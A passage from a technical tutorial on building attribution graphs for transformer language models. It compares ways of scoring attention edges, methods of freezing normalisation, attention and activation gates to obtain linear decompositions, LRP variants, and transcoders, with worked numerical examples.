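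A path with a high weight can still carry almost nothing. Each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so multiplying the first head's output by the second head's W_V may give nearly zero. The calculation therefore has to include both heads' OV matrices.

The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 triples. A path can pass through one head or none in each of the 12 layers, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths before we consider token positions or MLPs. Most of them probably matter little. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that removing all the two-head paths had only a small effect on its predictions, though they expect such paths to matter more in larger models. When the attention weights are held constant, matrix multiplication sums all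 the paths at once, so we don't need to list them.

This count covers only paths through OV parts. Tracing how one head changes a later head's attention weights takes different methods.

### Four ways to score an edge

An edge in a graph usually needs a single number. There are several ways to get one from a weight and a vector, and the choice can change which edge looks most important. In the next example, a head attends to three tokens, the OV part produces vectors with two entries, and only the second entry affects the logit we want to explain.

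| Source | Weight | Vector after the OV part | Weight × length | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | (0, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Token B | 0.15 | (6, −1) | 0.91 | −0.15 |
| Token C | 0.05 | (0, 8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first token has by far the largest raw attention weight. Token B has the largest weight times length, but it lowers the logit. Token C contributes the most to the logit.

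**Raw weight.** The attention weight is the easiest score to record, but it leaves out the vector it multiplies. This makes it most misleading for the tokens that tend to get the largest weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, using 992 Wikipedia passages and BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once. Punctuation and the separator token that marks the end of each paragraph received very large weights but contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its vector after the OV part was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

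In models that generate text, the first token commonly plays this role, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures how common sinks are by counting the heads in which the first token gets at least 30% of the attention. One explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one even when it has nothing useful to copy. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When there is no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token and do almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue from theory and experiments that sinks keep a deep model from mixing information across positions too much.

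A sink can matter even if it contributes nothing. If the first token takes 80% of the weight, tokens B and C share the remaining 20%. Masking out the first token would raise their weights fivefold, to 75% and 25%. A graph of contributions would not show this. Sinks may also carry information, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that they encode global information that shapes the output. It is safer to measure what the first token contributes than to delete its edges automatically.

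Kobayashi and colleagues recommend multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector after the OV part. It is important to measure the length there, not in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium, for instance, the first token's stream vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in a single attention layer, so a score based on the stream would make the sink look even larger.

This score's main weakness is that it leaves out direction. Two long, opposite vectors both score highly, although they sum to zero. A long vector may also have no effect on the output in question, as with most of token B's.

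Even so, weight times length can find edges that affect the output. In *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026), Manvi and Tajreen roughly approximated this score using the length of the value vector before multiplication by W_O. They left out edges from the first token, kept the 15 highest-scoring edges into the last position, and repeated this for four steps backwards. On prompts that GPT-2 small completes by repeating an earlier pattern, switching off the chosen edges lowered the correct token's logit by 4.42 on average, compared with 0.09 for the same number of random edges. This comparison favors the method because the chosen edges carry much more attention than random ones, and Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that they haven't measured how much of the gap this explains. Raw weights did nearly as well in their tests, but those tests also excluded edges from the first token.

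**Rollout.** A score from a single layer says nothing about what the source position had already received from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, address this with attention rollout, which averages the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer and mixes in the residual stream:

mixed pattern = 0.5 × attention pattern + 0.5 × identity.

The identity matrix represents what each position keeps from the layer before. Multiplying the mixed patterns of successive layers then gives the sum over all paths. Suppose that token 2 gives token 1 a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.4 in the second, and gives itself the rest. The mixed weights on token 1 are 0.4 and 0.2. After both layers, token 1's share of token 2 is 0.2 (directly, in the second layer) plus 0.8 × 0.4 (the 0.4 from the first layer, of which the second keeps 0.8), or 0.52.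 This is higher than the second layer's raw weight of 0.4.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's raw attention weight and its rollout score. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger model trained to classify the sentiment of reviews, they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. Both correlations were low, at 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

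Rollout leaves out the OV matrices and the MLPs, and it assumes that attention always supplies half of the result. It also overstates the influence of sinks. Suppose every later token gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in each layer. The mixed weight is 0.4, so each layer leaves the other tokens with 60% of their previous share, and after six layers they have less than 5%. Rollout would attribute about 95% of the result to the first token even if its value vectors were all zero. Abnar and Zuidema studied models in which every token can attend to every other, and they warn that in models whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, the scores need correcting for the extra attention that early tokens receive.

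**Contribution along a chosen direction.** The remaining choice is to pick a direction u in the residual stream and measure how much of it each edge supplies:

contribution = A_ij × u · (W_O W_V x_j).

To explain a prediction, u can be the direction that raises the predicted token's logit, or the difference between the directions for two competing tokens. To explain why a hidden unit is on, u can be the unit's input weights. These scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the head's total effect along u, which is 0.33 in the table above.

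The result depends on the choice of u and leaves out everything the head writes in other directions. For example, a head that repeats earlier patterns relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token and marks each position with the token before it. The earlier head's output mainly steers the later head's attention, so it could score close to zero along the logit direction even though the prediction depends on it.

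For a graph that explains one output, contribution along a direction is usually the best score because it matches the quantity the graph is meant to explain. Weight times length is useful for finding heads that write a lot in other directions. Rollout gives at most a quick overview of which tokens might matter. With any of these scores, if most of the top edges start at the first token even on unrelated prompts, the graph is probably showing attention sinks.

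### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the model that computes them, and that an explanation can be valid without being the only one possible. It also found that on some of the datasets a model with equal weights on every word did about as well, so those datasets couldn't settle the question. Both papers studied recurrent networks with one attention layer. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached an intermediate conclusion, that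 attention weights predict importance but only noisily.

More recent evidence from transformers suggests that much of the noise comes from treating all heads alike. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention weights to predict how much less likely a model's answer becomes when part of the prompt is removed. Averaging the weights over all heads gave quite inaccurate predictions for some models, such as Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers therefore learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals for each. On new examples, the sum of attention weights weighted by these coefficients did about as well as methods that run many removals for every prompt. Attention weights evidently contain information about causal effects, but only some heads predict these effects well, so a graph should keep each head's edges separate.

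### Training a model to use fewer connections

All these scores rank edges, but none removes any, because a softmax weight is never exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They added a second gate to every edge, which is either open or closed:

output_i = Σ_j G_ij × A_ij × W_O W_V x_j,

where G_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise. Here q_i and k_j are the query and key, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gate needs no new weights, so training can start from an existing model. The remaining attention weights are not rescaled when a gate closes. In the two-token example, closing the gate on token 2 would leave an output of 0.88, and closing both would leave 0.

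Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) at or below a target. A multiplier increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss rises above the target. This avoids having to guess how many edges each head needs, and it lets a head use several edges on one text and none on another.

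Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. For GPT-2, 0.22% is fewer than ten open edges per head on a 64-token text. The retrained OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In preliminary tests with longer texts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with about 0.4% of its edges open found hidden facts about as reliably as an ordinary version (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, 92.2% against 92.5% on another).

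The attention sink also largely disappeared. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer on. A likely reason is that a head can now do nothing by closing its gates, so it no longer needs a default token to attend to.

Circuits, the sets of parts that account for a particular behaviour, became smaller too. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by how much replacing their output changed the answer, then kept as few as they could while preserving 90% of the model's preference for the correct token. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, and the retrained one needed 9. Across all tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

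They also built attribution graphs, each of which covers one prompt and has features as nodes. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to represent one recognisable thing. These features came from transcoders, which are sparse models trained to reproduce the output of MLP layers. An edge between features at different positions has to pass through attention, and in an ordinary model dozens of heads may each contribute a little to it. On ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge in the retrained GPT-2 took on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (a pair of positions in one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so the analysis can skip them, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

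One of the graphs was for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which the model should complete with "small". In the retrained model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the logit for "small", and all five copied directly from the position of "large" to the last position. In the original model, it took more than forty heads to carry the same share.

These results show that a model can predict text almost as well with a tiny fraction of its attention edges, and that the retrained model is much easier to graph, but the original model may have relied on more than 0.22% of its edges. Draye and colleagues found that, on two tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. But only 5% to 10% of the retrained model's open edges were among the strongest in the corresponding head of the original, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly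 matched heads. Retraining evidently moved much of the computation onto new paths. It also updated the MLPs, so some of the computation may have moved out of attention altogether.

Draye and colleagues accept this and say that they aimed to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it. The retrained model is a good choice for anyone who can choose which model to use. But its graph can at most suggest hypotheses about how the original GPT-2 produced a given output, and each edge needs to be checked in the original.

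## Freezing the gates to get a linear map for one input

To freeze a prompt's gates, a researcher records the value each gate takes on that prompt and treats it as a constant. The remaining calculation only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so the output is a linear function of the input embeddings, plus a constant if the layers have biases. We can then divide the output among the parts that contributed to it.

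### The procedure

1. Run the prompt once and store every attention pattern, every normalisation divisor and every hidden unit's gate.
2. Treat the stored values as constants.
3. Choose a number to explain, such as the logit of the predicted token, and compute its derivative with respect to each source (an embedding, for example, or an earlier unit's output).
4. Multiply each derivative by the source's value to get its contribution.
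5. Add up the contributions and compare the total with the model's actual output.

In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the second step is done by calling `detach` on each gate. This stops derivatives from passing through the gate (a stop-gradient) but keeps its value, so the model's output doesn't change. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed doing this for attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes the same two quantities and uses transcoders to bypass the MLP gates.

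Suppose a head gives tokens A and B a weight of 0.5 each, and its OV part turns their vectors into the numbers 6 and −2. The next normalisation divides by 2, and a SiLU unit sums the results. The sum is 1, so the unit's gate is 0.731. The unit adds 10 times its activation to the logit.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the OV part | 6 | −2 |
| Times the attention weight (0.5) | 3 | −1 |
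| Divided by the normalisation divisor (2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Times the gate (0.731) | 1.10 | −0.37 |
| Times the effect on the logit (10) | 10.97 | −3.66 |

The two contributions add up to 7.31, which is exactly what the unit adds to the logit.

Without freezing, the contributions usually don't sum to the output, and normalisation causes the worst failure. Suppose RMSNorm receives the entries 3 and 4. Their root mean square is 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. With the divisor frozen, the first entry contributes all 0.85 and the second contributes nothing. Ordinary derivatives also include each entry's effect on the divisor, which gives contributions of 0.54 and −0.54. These sum to zero instead of 0.85 because multiplying both entries by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

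Ali and colleagues proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. Passing backwards through it with ordinary derivatives multiplies the total contribution by

1 − variance / (variance + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about 0.001% of the total is left. They also showed that the total generally changes in an attention head, because its scores and the vectors it copies both depend on the same tokens.

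### Ratio or derivative

With ReLU, there is no choice about what to freeze, because the gate's value, 0 or 1, is also ReLU's derivative. The frozen map therefore matches the ordinary derivative everywhere inside an activation region.

With a smooth activation function, the gate (the output divided by the input) generally differs from the slope of the function at that input, and we can use either one to get the linear map.

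| Sum z | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU output | −0.238 | −0.269 | 0.731 | 1.762 |
| Ratio of output to input | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Derivative | −0.091 | 0.072 | 0.928 | 1.091 |

Multiplying the sum by the frozen ratio gives SiLU's output, since 0.731 × 1 = 0.731. The derivative at the same point is 0.928, so multiplying by it gives the right output only after adding a constant of −0.197. For small changes in the sum, the derivative is more accurate. If the sum rises from 1 to 1.1, SiLU's output rises to 0.825. The derivative predicts 0.824 and the frozen ratio predicts 0.804.

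When the sum is −2, the ratio and the derivative have opposite signs. Suppose one part supplies the whole sum. With the ratio, its contribution is the unit's whole activation, −0.238. With the derivative, its contribution is +0.18, and a constant of −0.42 makes up the difference. The positive sign is correct for changes to the sum, because lowering it further would raise the activation toward zero. But a reader who took +0.18 as the part's share of the activation would get the sign wrong, so the ratio is the natural choice for a graph of contributions.

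### Bias terms

Freezing the gates doesn't remove biases. Suppose a ReLU unit computes

y = ReLU(2a + b − 3),

with a = 2 and b = 1. The unit is on and outputs 2. Source a contributes 4 and b contributes 1, so the inputs supply 5 in total and the bias supplies the other −3.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to handle the bias of −3: treat it as an extra hidden unit that always has the value 1, spread its share equally over the inputs, or leave it out. Equal spreading subtracts 1.5 from each input, so a gets 2.5 and b gets −0.5. Source b then appears to lower the output, although removing it would lower y from 2 to 1. Giving each layer's biases a separate node avoids this and keeps the total equal to the model's output.

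Many recent open models have no biases in their linear layers, so the problem mostly concerns older ones such as GPT-2. For models that do have biases, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) suggests testing the code by setting all the biases to zero and checking that the contributions of the input tokens add up exactly to the logit.

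GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and this vector makes its own contribution to the output. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing methods of this kind overlook positional encoding, so the contributions they compute don't sum to the output.

### Units with two inputs

Choosing what to freeze is harder for SwiGLU units, because both of their factors depend on the input. For example, a unit with a gate input of 1 and an up value of 2 outputs SiLU(1) × 2 = 1.462. The table shows how much of this output is attributed to the gate input and to the up value under different choices of what to freeze.

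| What we freeze | Gate input | Up value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary derivatives) | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |
| The sigmoid (SiLU's ratio) | 1.462 | 1.462 | 2.924 |
| The whole SiLU output | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| The sigmoid and the up value | 1.462 | 0 | 1.462 |
| The sigmoid and half of the product | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |

A linear map built from ordinary derivatives gives more than twice the true output. Freezing only the sigmoid, the factor of 0.731, gives exactly twice the true output, because what remains is still a product of two numbers that vary with the input, and the map counts the full product once for each.

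The last three rows all give the right total, but they lead to different graphs. Suppose part A supplies the gate input and part B supplies the up value. Freezing the SiLU output gives a graph with an edge only from B, while freezing the sigmoid and the up value gives one with an edge only from A. Both graphs are calculated correctly, although removing either A or B would make the unit's output zero.

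### Many linear maps give the same output

The gated unit's two inputs are 1 and 2, so a linear map reproduces its output whenever the weights satisfy

w1 × 1 + w2 × 2 = 1.462.

The weights (0, 0.731), (1.462, 0) and (−98.538, 50) all work. There are infinitely many solutions because there is only one equation for the two unknowns.

A whole model leaves far more freedom. Let x be the embedding of one token in the prompt and y the vector the model computes at the end. The matrix

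M = y xᵀ / (xᵀ x)

satisfies M x = y exactly. We could therefore build a linear map that reproduces the model's prediction from the prompt's first word alone and ignores every other word. It would match as exactly as any frozen model, although it contains no information about how the model reached the prediction.

An exact match is therefore not evidence that the edges are right. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the substitute model behind their graphs may use different mechanisms from the original, even though it matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied.

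The total is still worth checking because it shows whether the freezing worked. If it is close to zero, the final normalisation probably hasn't been frozen. If a single gated layer gives twice its true output, the code is treating both factors of a product as variables. A fixed discrepancy that disappears when we set the biases to zero means the graph is missing its bias nodes. A correct total doesn't help us choose between freezing rules, since all the sensible ones give it.

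### Golden's detached Jacobian

A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the normalisation divisors, attention patterns and activation gates of whole language models and computed the Jacobian of what remained, which he calls the detached Jacobian. It contains one matrix for each input token, and the model's final vector is

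y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k.

For Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices is 3,072 by 3,072. In SwiGLU units, Golden freezes the whole SiLU output and so attributes each unit's output entirely to the up value.

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, the largest model being a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. His main example was the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The relative error, defined as the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the output's entries, was around 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. In the revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), he used 64-bit numbers on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the error fell below 10⁻¹³. Because the error shrinks as the numbers become more precise, it is only rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian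 did not come close to reproducing the model's output.

Golden states that the match holds only at the input for which he computed the matrices, and that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away. The revised version of his paper therefore calls the models "pointwise linear" rather than locally linear, the term used in the first version. Unlike a ReLU network, a transformer has no region around the input in which one map holds, because almost any change to the embeddings also changes the attention weights, the divisors and the smooth gates. Golden adds that real prompts use only the embeddings of actual tokens, so the points in between may not matter much. But replacing one word with another changes the embeddings by a large amount, so a frozen map can't be relied on to predict the effect.

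Golden also found that, over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A stable rank near 1 means the matrix turns almost any vector into a multiple of a single output vector. When he translated the main output vectors into tokens, he found plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The main input vectors corresponded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it.

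These results come from one freezing rule, and another rule could give different matrices. The low rank is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even the uninformative matrix M above has a stable rank of exactly 1.

As a second kind of evidence, Golden computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He reports three such pilot examples and takes them as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. The examples do suggest that the matrices' outputs carry meaning the model can use, but they don't test how the map divides credit among input tokens, since a matrix that turned every vector into "Bridge" would have much the same effect.

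The full calculation requires so much computation that it is limited to short prompts. It took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B, and about 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B at 64-bit precision. An approximate version that finds only the largest singular vector for each token handled just over 400 tokens. A per-prompt graph usually requires less computation, because explaining one logit takes a single backward pass and doesn't require the full matrices.

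### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older family of methods for the same task. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards one layer at a time, with a rule for each kind of operation. In a linear layer, each input to a unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the unit's value. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the unit's relevance.

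Arras and colleagues proved that the main rules for transformers are equivalent to particular choices of what to freeze.

- Passing all of an activation function's relevance to its input is the same as freezing the ratio of output to input.
- Passing all of a product's relevance to one factor is the same as freezing the other factor.
- Splitting a product's relevance equally is the same as freezing half of the product.
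- Treating normalisation as a linear layer is the same as freezing its divisor.

The LRP rules are therefore a way of freezing gates, and two LRP methods differ in which gates they hold constant. In tests by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP also ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast when implemented with stop-gradients as it did in its developers' released software.

The main disagreement concerns attention. Ali and colleagues freeze the attention pattern, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors and none to the queries or keys. Later papers call this variant CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues object that it ignores the softmax instead of explaining it. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and passes it back through the softmax with the rule

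relevance of score i = score i × (R_i − A_i × ΣR),

where A_i is the attention weight, R_i is the relevance that the weight received, and ΣR is the total over all the weights in that row. The result then goes half to the query and half to the key.

The head from the two-token example has scores of 2 and 0, values of 1 and 5, and an output of 1.48. The two methods divide this output as follows.

| | Frozen attention (CP-LRP) | AttnLRP |
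|---|---|---|
| Token 1, through its value | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Token 2, through its value | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Token 1, through its key | 0 | −0.21 |
| Token 2, through its key | 0 | 0 |
| Receiving position, through its query | 0 | −0.21 |
| Left behind at the softmax | 0 | 1.16 |
| Total | 1.48 | 1.48 |

AttnLRP's negative numbers reflect an effect that frozen attention omits. A higher score for token 1 would draw attention away from token 2's larger value and lower the output. But AttnLRP leaves most of the output unassigned to any token. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax behaves as if it had a bias, because it still outputs equal positive weights when all its inputs are zero.

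Under the softmax rule, adding 10 to both scores also changes the relevance of token 1's score from −0.42 to −2.52 and that of token 2's score from 0 to 2.10, even though the attention weights stay the same. A bias in the keys can shift all the scores in a row this way, so the relevance partly reflects something that has no effect on the model.

A related weakness of equal splitting is that its results depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one of the numbers to zero would reduce the product from 24 to 0.

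You et al. also built two small image classifiers that used attention without a softmax. The classifiers computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither set of scores agreed with the effect of blanking out individual pixels, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07.

### Which rule works better?

You et al. compared frozen attention with AttnLRP on BERT by removing one token at a time and measuring the change in the output. On short film-review sentences, the average correlation with this change was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. Even the highest correlation is only moderate, as expected, because removing a token lets every gate change.

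A second test in the same paper was less favourable to frozen attention. It involved removing tokens in order of their scores, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measuring how far apart the two curves were. AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences (0.83 against 0.79), and frozen attention did better on the long reviews (6.75 against 6.36).

Arras and colleagues instead used subject-verb agreement. They collected about 29,000 sentences in which one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and its verb, and checked how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Their comparison included ALTI-Logit, which freezes attention and normalisation but doesn't trace contributions back through MLPs. The figures are percentages of the sentences that the model completed correctly.

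| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Ordinary derivative × input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8 | 77.5 | not tested | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

All three methods that freeze gates did far better than ordinary derivatives, which did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small. The ranking among the three depends on the model family, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why. The test also assumes that a model that gets the verb right relies on the subject's position. This is plausible, but an earlier token could hold the same information, and a method that correctly credited that token would score lower.

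Chen and colleagues complain that different LRP rules give different scores and that nothing shows which is better. When they trace credit back through an attention head, they assign a third each to the query, the key and the value. They report that their results are stable across reasonable alternatives. This equal split is also a convention, but their method labels each step with the branch it took, so a reader can at least see which part of the credit depends on the split.

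For a per-prompt graph, freezing attention is usually the better starting point. The resulting edges have a simple meaning (what one position copied from another), their effects add, and they don't depend on how the code groups its multiplications. However, the graph leaves out whatever determined where the model attended. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in their graph, and they suspect it acted mainly by affecting where the model attended.

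There is less evidence about how to handle gated MLP units. A reasonable approach is to compute the edges twice, once with the SiLU output frozen and once with equal splitting, and to trust edges more if they are large both times. An edge that appears only with equal splitting probably acts through the gate and is worth labelling that way. If the main conclusion from the graph changes between the two, it is a product of the freezing rule, and only an intervention on the model can show which version is right.

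| What to freeze | What this makes possible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation divisor | Contributions to the residual stream still add up after normalisation | Parts that matter because they rescale everything else in the stream |
| Attention pattern | Each edge between positions is an attention weight times a fixed matrix | Everything that acted through queries and keys |
| Ratio of an activation function's output to its input | A unit's activation divides in proportion to what each source added to its sum | How the gate would move if the sum changed |
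| SiLU output of a gated unit | All credit goes to the sources of the up value | Parts that opened or closed the gate |
| Sigmoid and up value of a gated unit | All credit goes to the sources of the gate input | Parts that supplied the up value |
| Sigmoid and half of the product | Both branches of a gated unit appear in the graph | Any reason for an equal split; with three or more factors, the shares depend on their grouping |
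| Whole output of an MLP | No choice about MLP gates is needed | Every path through the MLP, unless a transcoder replaces it |

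## Building and pruning a graph for one prompt

Freezing the gates lets us divide one number, such as a logit, among its sources. Building a graph requires the same division at every step between those sources and the output. The researcher chooses the nodes, computes what each node contributes to every later one, and removes the nodes and edges that barely affect the output.

The choice of nodes determines how much a reader can learn from the graph. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so a graph of whole components is fairly compact, but an edge from an MLP to a head doesn't show what information travels along it. Hidden units, often called neurons, are more specific, though each layer has thousands and many respond to several unrelated things. Features from a sparse model are usually easier to recognise, but someone has to train that model, and it only approximates the original.

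### Graphs of heads and MLPs

Chen and colleagues' UNPACK method builds a graph of heads and MLPs by passing credit backwards. At the last position, each component's credit is how much its output adds to the predicted token's logit, relative to the average over all tokens. The method then repeats two steps until the credit reaches the embeddings.

1. Divide a component's credit among the terms of its sum, in proportion to what each term supplied. The terms are source positions for a head and hidden units for an MLP.
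2. Pass each term's credit to the earlier components that produced it. For a hidden unit, these are the components that contributed to its weighted sum. For a head, a third of the credit goes to each of the key, query and value branches. The key and value branches continue at the source position, and the query branch continues at the position that is attending.

In the two-token example, token 1 contributes 0.88 and token 2 contributes 0.60. If the head receives a credit of 1, token 1 gets 0.60 of it and token 2 gets 0.40. Each of token 1's three branches then gets 0.20, and each of token 2's three gets 0.13.

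Dividing credit in proportion to contributions inflates it when the contributions nearly cancel. If two sources contribute 5 and −4, the total is 1, so a credit of 1 is split into credits of 5 and −4. After several layers, a few paths could have far more credit than the logit. Chen and colleagues therefore never let the divisor fall below 80% of the total absolute contribution. In this example the absolute total is 9, so the divisor becomes 7.2 and the credits shrink to 0.69 and −0.56. These sum to only 0.14, so some credit is lost at such steps.

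Because each step has a branch label, the graph can show how one head affects another. Researchers had earlier intervened on GPT-2 small and found a group of heads that suppress the repeated name (Bob) in prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. These heads change the queries of later heads that copy a name to the output. Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the copying heads on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads, leaving out the first layer. The suppressing heads had a median rank of 1 in the query branch, where they appeared every time, and 10 in the key branch, where they appeared only 48% of the time.

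A precursor, *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), also traces edges backwards through the residual stream. It scores an edge by how close a component's output is to the sum it helps to form. Its token scores are never negative and don't depend on which output token we want to explain, so they can't separate tokens that raised the logit for "Alice" from tokens that lowered it. In Chen and colleagues' test, it still found important input tokens about as well as UNPACK (0.084 against 0.085, where random scores get about zero).

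When UNPACK lists individual paths, it drops any credit below 0.001, so it can miss weak routes in deep models.

### Transcoders

When the graph's nodes are features, the MLP is the main obstacle to drawing edges between them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) explains that an MLP applies its activation function to hidden units, which may not correspond to features in any simple way. An edge from a feature before the MLP to one after it would have to pass through all those units, and could only be a local approximation.

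A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider layer that has few active units. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024), it computes

activations = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec × activations + b_dec,

where x is the MLP's input. Each unit of the transcoder is a feature, with a row of W_enc as its input vector and a column of W_dec as its output vector. Training minimises

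|MLP output − transcoder output|² + λ × (sum of the activations),

and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

A transcoder still contains a ReLU, but the ReLU is now inside a node. An edge ends at the feature's weighted sum, before the ReLU, and the next edge starts from the activation after it, so no edge crosses a nonlinear function. This would also work with hidden units as nodes, but researchers train transcoders because transcoder features are sparse and easier to interpret.

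*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the output from itself. The test model is built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's output vectors had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to those known vectors than the autoencoder's did.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these reads from the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

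output at layer L = Σ (W_dec from layer K to layer L × activations at layer K), for all K up to L.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten graphs, because models often strengthen the same information over many layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer graph had a path of length 7 with only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy, the average path from an embedding to the logit was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

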